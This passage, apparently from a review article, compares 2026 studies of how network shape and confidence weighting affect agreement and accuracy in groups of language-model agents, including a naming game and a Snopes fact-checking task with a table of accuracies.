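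The simulation result is weaker evidence against a central agent's pull than it seems. Even in the DeGroot model, connectivity determines how fast agents agree, while the final average depends on each agent's starting view and influence. Dhayalkar didn't vary the central agent's first view separately. Another of the paper's results is better evidence against such a pull. For three of the eight models, the final average hardly depended on the group's starting average, so a central agent's first view could have had little lasting effect either. For the other models, the starting average still mattered, so some pull could remain.

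In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which pairs of agents each choose one of two words and score when they match. Each agent's choice depends on its last five encounters. To simulate up to 100,000 agents, the researchers used tables of how likely each of four language models was to choose each word in every possible situation.

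Agreement took up to 12 times as long on networks with few links. On networks with a few very well-connected agents, those agents usually settled first, though the least connected took only about one and a half times as many rounds. The network's shape occasionally changed which word won. With 100,000 GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he", "she" won every run when any agent could meet any other, and "he" won every run when each agent had four fixed neighbours. But in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network.

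The papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Both find that the language model usually affects where a group ends up more than the network does, and Passaro and colleagues' finding on speed is consistent with that of Yazici and colleagues. Passaro and colleagues and Abedini and colleagues both find that hostile agents have the most influence in well-connected positions.

In the word game, neither word is correct and agents gain only by matching, so following a well-connected agent does no harm, but a forecaster who matches a wrong colleague is still wrong. Dhayalkar's task is closer to forecasting, because the agents state probabilities for claims that are mostly true or false. However, the 45 claims included predictions, such as whether people will land on Mars before 2040, only in the single exchanges. The groups discussed four claims, including whether the Great Wall is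 visible from the Moon, and none was about the future.

### Did weighting make agents more accurate?

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest gains. Seven agents judged whether 448 claims checked by the website Snopes were true. In the star network, the central agent received the other six agents' judgements and stated confidence once, then gave the group's answer. Software, not the language model, combined the judgements, weighting each by its confidence and applying a self-weight setting between 0 and 1 to the central agent's own.

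| Self-weight setting | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (others only) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 1 (own judgement only) | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| No numerical weights | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The figures are the proportion of claims the centre judged correctly. If all seven agents are equally confident, a setting of 0.5 gives each a seventh of the weight. A setting of 0.75 gives the centre a third and each of the others a ninth, so the centre drops its own judgement only when at least five of the other six disagree with it. The standard errors are as large as 0.09, so the advantage of 0.75 over 0.5 could be noise, although it appears in all three models. The gain over using no numerical weights is larger, at about 0.10 to 0.11, but that comparison removes both the self-weight and the stated confidence, so it cannot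 show which of them helped.

Numerical weights also helped in networks with no central agent. When all seven GPT-4o agents read one another for up to ten rounds, accuracy was 0.85 with a self-weight of 0.75, compared with 0.76 when no weights were used. Denser networks agreed sooner, but Han and colleagues warn that they can also settle on a wrong answer with high confidence.

In the star network, a higher self-weight makes the group's answer depend more on the central agent. The accuracy gain therefore came with a stronger pull, and it would carry over to forecasts only if the central agent's judgement were good enough to justify the extra weight.
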